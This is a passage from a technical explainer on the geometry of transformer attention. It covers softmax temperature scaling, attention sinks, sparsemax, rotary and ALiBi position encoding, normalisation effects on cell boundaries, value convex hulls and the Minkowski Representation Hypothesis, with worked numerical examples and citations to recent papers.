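With $\rho=0.5$ and 1,000 tokens, this gives 3% for $\gamma=1$, 50% for $\gamma=2$ and 97% for $\gamma=3$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the winner's weight goes to zero as $N$ grows. Attention then averages all the tokens and, without a residual connection, makes them point in a single direction. If $\gamma$ is above that threshold, the weight goes to one, so each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing useful. All the losing tokens tie, which is the worst case for the bound of Su and Liu. The factor $\log N$ grows just fast enough to offset the number of losing tokens.

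Real tokens do not tie so neatly. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace the single margin with a count. For each gap $t$, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens, including the winner, whose score is within $t$ of the top. They define

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

and compare it with the inverse temperature, the factor that multiplies the scores. If the inverse temperature grows more slowly than $\Lambda$ as the context gets longer, the two largest weights become indistinguishable. If it grows faster, all the weight goes to the winner.

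The result concerns long contexts, but the query $(1,1)$ illustrates the calculation. B, D and C score 1, 1.3 and 4 below A, which gives ratios of $\log2/1=0.69$, $\log3/1.3=0.85$ and $\log4/4=0.35$. The largest ratio comes from counting the tokens from A down to D, which has no cell, so a token can affect how sharp a head is even if it never has the highest score.

For Chen's equally spaced tokens, $\Lambda=\log N/(1-\rho)$, which recovers the logarithmic rule. Other arrangements of scores give other rules. Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window, and it predicted text best when the factor grew roughly as $(\log N)^2$ or $(\log N)^{2.5}$. In a small GPT model that learned a separate inverse temperature for each position, the best-fitting power of $\log N$ was between about 0.35 and 0.5. Estimates from the attention scores alone were 1.7 to 2.3 for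 Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model. The Qwen estimates come from only nine documents, so the exact powers are less certain than the direction of the difference. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically, showing that the right temperature depends on how densely keys are packed around the query.

These methods all multiply every score of a given query by the same number. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes a variant in which a small network computes the temperature from the query, but it still applies one factor to all of that query's scores. For any given queries and keys, none of these changes can alter which key scores highest, so two models can have identical cells and very different outputs.

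Hayase and Karakida also found queries that belong to no single cell. In 7 to 9% of the Qwen attention rows (one row holds one query's scores) and 3 to 6% of those from the small GPT, the highest score was tied to within numerical precision. Rounding may account for some of these ties. Whatever the cause, no tied token can get more than half the weight at any positive temperature.

### How concentrated trained heads are

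The bounds allow almost anything between a uniform average and all the weight on one token, so we need measurements of trained models. A common measure is the number of tokens needed to cover a fixed share of the weight. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, uses the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90%, divided by the number the query can attend to. Uniform attention scores about 0.9 on this measure, while a head that concentrates on a few tokens scores near zero. In the model the study examined, one head put 94% of its weight on the first token. Two others put 26 to 29% on the current token and 10 to 13% on the previous one, and spread the rest.

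Attention concentration varies with depth. *ProxyAttn* (2025), a method for speeding up attention, examined a Llama model on texts of 8,000 tokens and found very dense attention in the first layer. In later layers, the top 1,024 tokens for one head also held much of the weight in other heads, and the heads differed mainly in how sharply they focused on those tokens. *SemShareKV* (2025) found in three language models that deeper layers need fewer tokens to cover a given share of attention. But it averaged the heads before counting, so its counts don't show how concentrated each head is, because several sharp heads that select different tokens look diffuse after averaging.

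Few heads appear to search the whole context for a relevant token. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on long-range retrieval. Only a small subset, mostly in later layers, scored highly, and the same heads did so on different documents. Most of the others relied on nearby tokens or on attention sinks, described below.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) looked at all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 102,400 queries from windows of 2,048 tokens. It sorted the non-sink attention weight into twelve named operations, such as attending to tokens 9 to 16 positions back, to a matching quotation mark, or to an earlier occurrence of the current token. These operations accounted for 82.7% of that weight, but individual heads rarely specialised. In the median head, the largest operation held less than a quarter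 of the weight. A third of the heads carried half of all the non-sink weight.

These figures are averages over many queries. A head that averages 30% on its winner might put 30% on it for every query, or 90% for some queries and very little for the rest. The winner would be a poor guide to the output in the first case, but a good guide for some queries in the second. To judge a cell, we therefore need the distribution of the winner's weight over the queries that actually fall in it.

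### When the same token almost always wins

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives a large share of the attention weight from most queries regardless of its meaning. Sinks take up much of the attention in current language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracked the 1,000 most frequent token types in several models. These types filled 64 to 68% of the positions in the text but received only 18 to 42% of the attention. Almost all the shortfall went to the first position. By rough arithmetic, that position receives between a third and three quarters of all attention, depending on the model.

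Individual heads can be more extreme. *Sentinel* (2025), a method for compressing context, reports on seven heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B on a question-answering dataset. Four of them put between 74 and 96% of their attention weight on sink tokens, and the other three put at least 84% on the question. *Sentinel* selected heads whose attention counted against a sentence being relevant, so these seven are not a representative sample.

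A sink's cell contains most of the queries that the head produces. If the first token's weight averages 94%, it falls below one half for at most 12% of queries, so at least 88% of queries lie in that token's cell. Such heads also need a wide spread of scores, which must be at least 10.4 to give one token 94% of the weight in a context of 2,048 tokens.

The sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head cannot ignore every token, but it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore scores heads by the attention to the first token, the size of that token's value vector, and the size of the head's output. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* spread the sink's weight evenly over the last 64 tokens instead. At the layers tested,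 this harmed the model more than switching the head off.

When the winning token's value vector is short, the losing tokens can supply most of the output. Suppose the winner is a sink with 94% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, and the other tokens share the remaining 6% and have value vectors of length 5 that point in similar directions. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.094 and the others together contribute one of length about 0.3, so the sink supplies less than a quarter of the output.

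A sink's cell can therefore usually predict the output and still be of little use, because the prediction is "close to zero" for nearly every input. To find out what distinguishes one input from another, we can leave out the sink and divide its cell according to which key comes second, which gives the cells of the remaining keys. Even then, the results for Mistral-7B suggest that the weights may be spread out, with the top remaining token holding only a modest share of the remaining weight.

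### Exact pieces with sparsemax

The lack of exact linear regions comes from softmax. Sparsemax, a replacement that Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, has them at every positive temperature. It divides the scores by $\tau$ and takes the closest point, in ordinary distance, among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one. The result is

$$p_j=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_j}{\tau}-\theta\right),$$

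where the threshold $\theta$ makes the weights sum to one. Tokens below the threshold get a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose that $m$ tokens get positive weight, and let $S$ be the set of those tokens. Adding up their weights gives

$$\theta=\frac1m\left(\sum_{j\in S}\frac{s_j}{\tau}-1\right).$$

With fixed keys, the scores are linear in the query, so $\theta$ and the weights are affine in the query as long as $S$ stays the same. $S$ stays the same while its members score above $\tau\theta$ and all other tokens score at or below it, and these conditions are linear inequalities in the query. Each set $S$ that occurs therefore has a polytope of queries on which the head's output is exactly affine. The output may be the same affine function on neighbouring polytopes, which then join into one linear region.

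We can follow this in the four-key example along the queries $(t,t)$ at $\tau=1$. All four tokens have positive weight until $t\approx0.10$, where C's weight reaches zero. D's weight reaches zero at $t=0.625$ and B's at $t=1$, after which A has all the weight. While A, B and D remain, A's weight is exactly $(3.5q_1-1.2q_2+1)/3$. At $(0.5,0.5)$, A gets 72%, B 22% and D 7%. Softmax weights change smoothly along the same line and never reach zero.

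Under sparsemax, a token gets all the weight when its margin is at least $\tau$. This region is the trimmed cell of Su and Liu with $\delta=\tau$, but here the output equals the winner's value exactly. For keys of 64 entries, the required raw margin is 8 at any context length. If the margin $\delta$ is smaller than $\tau$, the winner's weight is still at least $\delta/\tau$, because it exceeds every other positive weight by at least that amount, or equals 1 if there are no others. A margin of half the temperature therefore guarantees the winner at least 50% of the weight at any context length, compared with only 0.16% under softmax among 1,000 tokens.

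Sparsemax's regions are exact, but there are more of them. With $N$ tokens, up to $2^N-1$ sets could have positive weight, although the geometry of the keys rules many of them out. The regions are also no longer cones, because lengthening a query doesn't change which token scores highest but can reduce other tokens' weights to zero. A description of sparsemax therefore has to include the query's length.

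Sparsemax belongs to a family called entmax, with a parameter $\alpha$ that equals 1 for softmax and 2 for sparsemax. In between, the weights are

$$p_j=\max\!\left(0,\ (\alpha-1)\frac{s_j}{\tau}-\theta\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The weights can still be exactly zero, and a token gets all the weight once its margin reaches $\tau/(\alpha-1)$. But where several tokens share the weight, the weights are no longer affine. At $\alpha=1.5$, a token $l$ joins the set $S$ of tokens with nonzero weight where $\sum_{j\in S}(s_j-s_l)^2=4\tau^2$. This boundary is generally curved when $S$ has two or more members, so exact zeros alone don't guarantee polytopes.

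Hashemi and colleagues make attention piecewise linear in a different way, by replacing the multiplications and exponentials with additions and maxima. On Quickselect, an algorithm that finds an item of a given rank in a list, their attention stayed sharp when the input grew from 8 items to 1,024, while softmax attention spread out. *TabICLv2* still uses softmax, partly because the alternatives need specialised code and do not work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. Veličković and colleagues list sparsemax and entmax among the ways around their theorem, but acknowledge that such designs have had less success at scale than the standard transformer.

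## How position, context and normalisation move the boundaries

The cells have flat boundaries if the keys stay fixed while the query varies. In a transformer, the keys and query come from the same token vectors, and the model also adjusts them for position and length. Some of these adjustments bend the boundaries, and others only move them.

### When queries and keys vary together

Let $M = W_QW_K^\top$, so that the token at position $i$ gives token $j$ the score $x_iMx_j^\top$. Token $a$ then beats token $b$ when

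$$x_i M (x_a - x_b)^\top > 0 .$$

The left side is bilinear because it multiplies entries of $x_i$ by entries of $x_a$ and $x_b$. It is linear in $x_i$ when the other vectors are fixed, and linear in $x_a$ and $x_b$ when $x_i$ is fixed. The boundaries are therefore flat if we fix either the context or $x_i$. Fixing the context gives the familiar cells. Fixing $x_i$ and varying one earlier token $x_a$ gives a half-space, which contains the values of $x_a$ for which that token scores higher than all the others. When everything varies, the boundaries curve and are given by the quadratic inequalities that Su and Liu describe.

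A single varying token is enough to produce a curve if it attends to itself. It prefers itself to token $b$ when $x_iMx_i^\top > x_iMx_b^\top$, and the left side is now quadratic in $x_i$. In the simplest case $M$ is the identity matrix, and completing the square gives

$$\left\|x_i-\tfrac12x_b\right\|^2 > \tfrac14\|x_b\|^2 .$$

In the plane, with $x_b=(2,0)$, the token selects $b$ when it lies inside the circle of radius 1 around $(1,0)$, and selects itself when it lies outside. At $(1,0.5)$, its score with itself is 1.25 and its score with $b$ is 2, while at $(1,2)$ the scores are 5 and 2. Each further context token adds a circle, and the token selects itself only when it lies outside all of them, so the region where it selects itself is not convex. The boundary between any two other tokens is still a straight line.

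The curve changes with the matrix $M$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) splits $M$ into a symmetric part, which gives two tokens the same score whichever is the query, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the tokens swap roles. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing when a token scores itself, so the quadratic term comes entirely from the symmetric part. In GPT-2, Li found that heads attending to the previous token tend to have a larger antisymmetric share, while heads attending to repeats of the current token tend to have a smaller one.

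### Rotary encoding turns the keys

Without position information, two copies of a token have the same key in the first layer, so they get the same attention score from every query. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) use repeated tokens to prove that a head without position encoding cannot learn to attend reliably to the previous token.

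Rotary position encoding, which the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use, breaks such ties. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by 1 radian per token. Later pairs turn more and more slowly, down to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian in the standard setting. If $R$ is the rotation for one position, the score is

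$$(R^i q)\cdot(R^j k)=q\cdot R^{\,j-i}k .$$

Only the distance between the query and key positions matters, so we can keep the query fixed and rotate each key back by angles that depend on its distance from the query. This moves the sites of the power diagram but preserves their lengths, so the weights don't change and the boundaries are still flat and pass through the origin.

Suppose the current token and the one before it both have the key $(1,0)$, and the head has a single pair that turns by 1 radian per token. The earlier key turns clockwise to $(0.54,-0.84)$. The boundary bisects the angle between the keys, 28.6° from each. The query $(1,0)$ now selects the current token, with scores of 1 and 0.54, while $(0,-1)$ selects the earlier one, with scores of 0 and 0.84.

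At the next position, every earlier key turns by one more step. The existing cells rotate together without changing shape, and then the new token's key cuts into them.

A single pair cannot separate all positions. At 1 radian per token, 44 tokens make almost exactly seven full turns, so a copy 44 positions back has a key only about 1° from the current one. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pair turning by more than $2\pi/n$ radians per token can fail to separate positions in a context of $n$ tokens. The other pairs help to separate them. In a head with 64-entry queries, the second pair turns by about 0.75 radians per token, so after 44 tokens it is roughly at right angles to where it started.

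Barbero and colleagues show that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance only under special conditions, though people often leave out those conditions. For any nonzero query and any distance, they construct a key that scores highest at exactly that distance. If the entries of queries and keys are independent Gaussian noise, the expected score is zero at every distance.

The preferred distance also depends on what the tokens are. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the contribution of one pair as

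$$\mu_q\mu_k\cos\big((j-i)g+\varphi_k-\varphi_q\big),$$

where $g$ is the pair's turning speed, $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$ are the lengths of its query and key parts, and $\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_k$ are their angles before rotation. These angles come from the token vectors, so a change of word can shift the distance at which the score peaks. We cannot in general split a boundary into one part for content and another for position.

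Their alternative, PoPE, sets the lengths by content alone and the angles by position plus a learned constant. On a task that requires, for example, finding the character three places to the left of "z" in a string, a transformer with rotary encoding reached 11% accuracy and one with PoPE reached 95%. The gain on ordinary text was small. In their largest language model, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.85 with rotary encoding and 15.45 with PoPE. PoPE also applies a smooth function to each entry of the query to make it positive, so its boundaries are flat in the space of the resulting lengths but generally curved in the space of the original query.

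### Position vectors and distance penalties

*Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes how older models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Ignoring normalisation, the first-layer key of a token with embedding $e_j$ and position vector $p_j$ is $e_jW_K+p_jW_K$. A query $q$ scores copies of a token at positions $a$ and $b$ equally when $q\cdot(p_a-p_b)W_K=0$, so the boundary between them doesn't depend on the token. Under rotary encoding, the boundary also depends on the token's key.

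ALiBi, used in the BLOOM language models, leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. If $d_j$ is the distance to token $j$ and $m$ the penalty per position, the boundary between $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$q\cdot(k_a-k_b)=m(d_a-d_b).$$

The cells still form a power diagram, with weights $\|k_j\|^2-2md_j$, but they are no longer cones. Suppose $m=0.25$, the current token has the key $(1,0)$, and a token four positions back has the key $(0,1)$. The boundary between their cells is $q_2-q_1=1$. The query $(0.2,0.8)$ is in the current token's cell, but doubling it to $(0.4,1.6)$ moves it into the earlier token's cell.

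When a query vector is short, the distance penalties outweigh the dot products, and the nearest token gets the highest score. A key inside the convex hull of the other keys can therefore gain a cell around the origin if its token is the nearest. If two tokens have the same key, the farther one never gets the highest score.

### The causal mask changes the number of cells

The causal mask excludes later tokens by adding minus infinity to their scores. At the first position, a single cell fills the whole query space, and at position $i$ there are at most $i$ cells.

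The causal mask leaves the boundary between two available tokens in place but affects their weights, because the softmax denominator at position $i$ has $i$ terms. A model with rotary encoding can therefore respond to absolute position, but this signal is limited. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which models with a causal mask and no position encoding learned a bias towards the start of a sequence but not towards other places.

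Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position adds to a prediction from distance alone. In the most affected head of each model, absolute position explained a further 5% of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, 11% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% in Mistral-7B. Most of the effect was in the first 25 tokens. Removing the mask reduced the effect to 9–35% of its original size. They attribute the remainder to position information in the residual stream, and this information can move boundaries.

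This division is approximate. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that removing the mask changes the vectors throughout the network. Their regression formula also predicts scores, which a head computes before it applies the softmax denominator.

The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its stream vector at every layer depends only on that token. If a model starts every text with the same marker, the marker's key before rotation is the same in every context. This key often belongs to the attention sink, so part of the cell structure carries over to new texts even though the other keys change.

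### How trained heads divide position and content

Fast rotary pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens well, but they make comparisons of content depend heavily on distance. Slow pairs hardly turn over short distances, so they suit comparisons of content. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B mostly uses slow pairs this way. They measured the length of each pair in the queries and keys, which limits how much the pair can contribute to a score, and found the greatest lengths among the slow pairs. In the first layer, one head that attended to the current token and another that attended to the previous token relied on the fastest pairs instead.

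Some heads combine position and content. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. Barbero and colleagues think that its fast pairs detect the apostrophe's position while a slow pair tracks the marker.

For heads that attend to a fixed distance, the cells can be described briefly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for heads that gave an average of at least 10% of their weight to the token at some fixed distance from 0 to 4. In these heads, the queries or the keys were almost parallel before rotation. If all the keys are nearly identical, the sites are rotated copies of one key, and each cell corresponds to a distance, whatever the words are. On random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same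 distance, so their rule holds on new inputs. However, a 10% average is a low threshold, and the token at that distance may not receive the most weight for every query.

Urrutia and colleagues call a head positional on an input if swapping the vectors of earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. They prove that a head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic on the same input must give nearly equal scores to all earlier tokens. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reading 256 pairs of names and colours, early heads were more positional and later ones more symbolic. Coordinate pairs that rotate moderately fast behaved positionally and those that rotate slowly behaved symbolically, in agreement with Barbero and colleagues.

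We can also estimate from the weights how far rotation could move a head's boundaries. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) divides the squared size of the change that rotation makes to $M$ by the squared size of $M$, and averages this ratio over distances. A value of zero means the scores do not depend on any of the distances included. Low values tended to occur in induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. In four models, the rank correlation between the ratio and induction strength was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ratio measures how much position could affect a head's scores, so position may still have no effect on real inputs even when the ratio is high.

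Heads that behave the same way can have different $M$ depending on how the model encodes position. Li ranked the heads of seven models by the imaginary share of $M$'s eigenvalues, a sign of rotation. The median percentile of the five strongest previous-token heads ranged from 79 to 89 across the three rotary models and from 14 to 26 across the four models with learned position vectors or ALiBi. The difference has $p=0.029$, the lowest value possible with seven models. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching adjacent position vectors, much as it would match content.

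### Normalisation keeps some boundaries flat

RMS normalisation divides a vector $x$ of $d$ entries by $r(x)=\|x\|/\sqrt d$, ignoring a tiny constant that keeps the divisor above zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which we can absorb into $W_Q$. With a query bias $b_Q$, the query is $xW_Q/r(x)+b_Q$. Token $a$ beats token $b$ when

$$xW_Q\cdot(k_a-k_b)+r(x)\,b_Q\cdot(k_a-k_b)>0 .$$

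Without a bias, the second term vanishes and the boundary is exactly the same as without normalisation. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, a linear step that we can absorb into $W_Q$ too. But it usually adds its own learned bias, which acts as a query bias.

Su and Liu leave out normalisation because it is not piecewise linear, but we can include it when describing the cells of a head without biases. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B use RMS normalisation and have no query biases. With fixed keys, these models' cells therefore also have flat sides in the unnormalised stream. Qwen2.5-7B has query biases, which generally curve the boundaries by an amount that depends on the size of the biases. Cheng and colleagues contradict themselves on whether these biases are large.

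Suppose the stream vector $x$ has three entries, the first term is $x_3$, and the bias contributes $-r(x)$. Token $a$ wins when $x_3>\|x\|/\sqrt3$, which is the inside of a circular cone with sides 54.7° from the third axis. Without the bias, it would win whenever $x_3>0$. Token $b$ wins everywhere outside the cone, a region that is not convex. In terms of the normalised vector $y=x/r(x)$, the boundary is still a plane, $y_3=1$. Since $x$ and $2x$ have the same normalised vector, the length of a stream vector no longer affects which token wins, even with a bias.

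Normalising the context tokens does move the boundaries, because it divides each key by its own number. If normalisation shortens one key from $(2,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and leaves another at $(0,1)$, their boundary turns from $q_2=2q_1$ to $q_2=q_1$. In the earlier example with the circle, RMS normalisation gives both tokens the same length, so no other token can score higher than the current token does with itself, and the circle disappears.

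### A table for one-layer models

In a one-layer model with a finite vocabulary, we can replace the cells with a table of scores. Urrutia and colleagues write a score as a function of two vectors and their positions. In such a model, each vector depends only on its token, or on its token and position if the model adds position vectors. The table can therefore list every possible score, including the effects of normalisation and biases.

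Suppose a model has two tokens, A and B, and one rotary pair that turns by 1 radian per token. A has the key $(1,0)$, B has the key $(0,1)$, and both have the query $(0,1)$. For contexts of up to four tokens, the scores are:

| Token attended to | Current position | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.14 |
| B | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |

The current token selects the previous token if the current token is A and the previous one is B. Otherwise, it selects itself. These eight numbers determine which token the last position selects in each of the 30 possible sequences, and softmax turns them into exact weights. The table still works when queries and keys vary together because it covers only the vectors that the model can produce.

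For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 possible distances, a full table for one rotary head would have 2.5 trillion entries. Nobody could read it all, although the embeddings and two small matrices generate every entry. The same kind of table describes the first layer of a deeper model. From the second layer on, a token's vector also depends on the text before it. There are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000.

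## What the values allow a head to output

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors and always lies in their convex hull. The query and keys determine only where in the hull it lies. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) calls the hull an output cage and conjectures that this constraint makes a network harder to adjust during training. In its experiments, models without the constraint were less sensitive to hyperparameters.

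The hull is the same at every temperature. For given token vectors, rotary encoding doesn't change the hull either, because it rotates queries and keys but not values. Under a causal mask, the hull at position $i$ is formed from only the first $i$ values, so it can grow but never shrink as the text goes on.

### Which outputs are impossible

An interpreter can use the hull to identify outputs that a head cannot produce in a given context. If no value has a positive third entry, the output can't have one either. In the four-key example, the tokens A, B, C and D have the values 10, 0, −10 and 0, so no query can produce an output of 12.

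When there are few tokens and the values have many dimensions, the hull excludes almost all of the value space. The hull of $N$ points has at most $N-1$ dimensions, so in the original transformer, where a value has 64 entries, any context of 64 tokens or fewer gives a hull with no volume. The values may also span fewer dimensions than their number allows. *LimiX-2M* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, proves that if all the token vectors lie in one plane, each head's output also lies in a plane, and the combined output of $H$ heads has at most $2H$ dimensions.

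We can check whether a vector lies in the hull of the values by searching for non-negative weights that sum to one and combine the values into that vector. *MANAR* (2026) ran this check on pretrained image, speech and language models after adding a memory to their attention layers and keeping the original parameters frozen. In many layers, more than half of the outputs fell outside the hull, which is impossible for an ordinary head.

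The hull contains no information about which query leads to which output. In the four-key example at $\tau=1$, the query $(3,3)$ gives an output of 9.3. Swapping the keys of A and B changes that output to about 0.5, but the hull still runs from −10 to 10.

If we also know which token wins, the range narrows. If A wins, its weight is at least as large as C's, so the output lies between 0 and 10. If B wins, neither A nor C can have more than half the weight, so the output lies between −5 and 5. In general, if we average every set of values that includes the winner's, weighting the values in each set equally, the output lies in the convex hull of those averages. This holds at any temperature and however small the winner's margin, but it still leaves a wide range.

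### Points in the hull that no query reaches

Some points in the hull may be out of reach for a particular head. Suppose D has the value 100 and the other three tokens have the value 0. The hull now runs from 0 to 100. But D's score is always a weighted average of the other scores, and softmax turns this into a geometric average of the weights:

$$p_D=p_A^{0.36}\,p_B^{0.42}\,p_C^{0.22}.$$

Since the four weights sum to one, $p_D$ can't exceed about 0.26. The output therefore never exceeds 26, whatever the query or temperature.

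A head can reach every point in the interior of the hull if its queries can produce every combination of positive weights. This requires that there be at most $d_k+1$ keys, or 65 when queries have 64 entries, and that the keys be in general position. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) similarly argues that a head whose size is smaller than the sequence length cannot represent arbitrary context vectors.

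This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every token's value equals its key, the outputs fill the interior of the hull for any number of tokens. How much of the hull a head can use therefore depends on how its keys and values are paired.

The pairing also matters when the query stays fixed and the context changes. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds a single number read from the output by using the pairs of score and value that each token could have. If token $j$ has the score $s_j$ and contributes the number $h_j$, then at $\tau=1$ the output exceeds a level $\lambda$ exactly when

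$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0.$$

For each token, the method takes the largest term that the token's possible pairs allow, then adds up these terms. The total falls as $\lambda$ rises, and the value of $\lambda$ at which it reaches zero is an upper bound on the output.

For example, suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, while the other has either score 0 and value 10 or score −3 and value 20. The values alone allow outputs up to 20. The score-value pairs limit the output to 5, because the value 10 gets half the weight and the value 20 gets less than 5%.

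### When a cell boundary has no effect

Under hard attention, the output stays the same when a query moves between neighbouring cells whose winning tokens have the same value. If C's value were 0 instead of −10, for example, B's and C's cells would both return 0. At a positive temperature, the output would then be ten times A's weight, so moving from B's cell to C's would change the output only if it changed A's weight.

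This happens with ordinary text. In the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, two copies of a word have the same value but usually different keys. Queries on either side of the boundary between their cells attend to different positions, but hard attention returns the same vector for both. Su and Liu note that the output matrix also merges cells whose values differ only in directions that the matrix maps to zero, so the boundary between those cells has no effect on the residual stream.

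When the values do differ, we can estimate how much the boundary matters. With two tokens $a$ and $b$, the output is $v_b+p_a(v_a-v_b)$, and it changes fastest at the boundary, where the rate is

$$\frac{\|v_a-v_b\|\,\|k_a-k_b\|}{4\tau}.$$

A long list of cells could therefore be shortened by merging neighbouring cells whose values are nearly equal after the output matrix is applied. This loses little accuracy, at least when attention is sharp.

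### Adding several heads

The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Suppose two heads read the same two tokens. After each head's output matrix is applied, the tokens' values are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ in the first head and $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the second. The convex hulls of these values are a horizontal segment of length 2 and a vertical segment of length 1, and their Minkowski sum is a rectangle. If the second token gets half the weight in the first head and a fifth in the second, the combined output is $(1,0.2)$.

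*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) proves that a multi-head layer's output always lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' projected hulls. Adding the output to the residual stream shifts the whole set by the current stream vector.

The Minkowski sum can include many outputs that the layer never produces. If the two heads in the example have the same query and key matrices, they always give the second token the same weight, so their combined output stays on the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and never reaches the rest of the rectangle. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that the outputs fill the Minkowski sum if each head can produce any weights. The weights must also be able to vary independently between heads, even though all the heads compute their queries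 from the same stream vector.

Balestriero and colleagues also bound the dimension of the output by counting the positive attention weights in every head. Softmax makes every weight positive, so the bound is the number of available tokens times the number of heads. For the original transformer, with eight heads and 512 stream entries, the bound no longer restricts the dimension once there are 64 tokens.

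### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The hulls above belong to one layer and one context. Fel and colleagues propose that a similar structure describes a layer's activations across many inputs. They studied DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It represents an image with 261 tokens, 256 of them for patches, and each token has 768 entries.

They began with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores features as nearly perpendicular directions and uses only a few of them for any one input. To find these directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned vectors. It learned 32,000 vectors from 1.4 million images, used eight per token, and accounted for more than 88% of the variance.

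Several findings did not fit the linear picture well. Some vectors were more alike than random vectors would be, and others formed opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Three vectors that encode position were active throughout the dataset. Within a single image, patches varied smoothly between a few extremes, and most of this structure remained after Fel and colleagues removed the directions that encode position.

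"Into the Rabbit Hull" suggests that each activation is a sum of points from a few convex polytopes, whose corners it calls archetypes. A patch showing a rabbit might combine points from polytopes of animals, positions and depths. The set of all activations would then be the Minkowski sum of these polytopes. A concept would be a landmark or a region around it, and an activation would express the concept by lying near that landmark.

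Multi-head attention produces sums of this form, but that alone does not establish the hypothesis. The corners of a head's hull are values of the current image, so they change from image to image, while the hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share. The hypothesis also requires that only a few polytopes contribute to each activation. But every head in an attention layer contributes a term, although attention sinks can make some of these terms small. The feed-forward layers and the residual stream add terms that the theorem does not cover.

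Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis in three ways on tokens from the last layer.

They first compared two kinds of path between tokens. Straight lines soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through chains of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. They take this as support for the hypothesis that activations lie in a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes. But such a sum is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits the hypothesis only if real activations occupy a small part of the sum, as they might if each activation combines points from only a few polytopes. The paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to the data partly because they run through data points.

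Next, they rebuilt the tokens of an image as weighted averages of archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, the reconstruction was at least as good as the sparse autoencoder's. Ten is few for vectors of 768 entries, which suggests that the tokens of one image lie close to a small polytope. If they fitted the archetypes to each image separately, however, the comparison favours the archetypes, because the autoencoder has to use the same dictionary for all images.

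Finally, they found that archetypes tend to be active together in groups, as the hypothesis predicts. The groups appeared as blocks after they sorted the archetypes by cluster, but other kinds of correlated features could produce blocks too.

If the hypothesis is right, steering (adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour) should have an increasing effect until the activation reaches an archetype. Pushing further should take the activation away from anything the model normally produces. Fel and colleagues cite reports that steering stops working, or reverses, when the added vector is too large. Normalisation could also explain a plateau, because once the vector is large enough to dominate the normalised stream, lengthening it changes little.

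They also prove that final activations generally do not reveal which polytopes produced them. The 2-by-1 rectangle above could come from two heads, or from three heads with horizontal segments of lengths 0.5 and 1.5 and a vertical segment of length 1. Recovering the individual polytopes requires data from inside the model, such as each head's output. They expect such data to show separate blocks for each head and subspaces that add up across heads.

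Fel and colleagues call all this a working hypothesis. They describe their evidence as observational and specific to DINOv2-B, and they do not claim that it contradicts the linear view.

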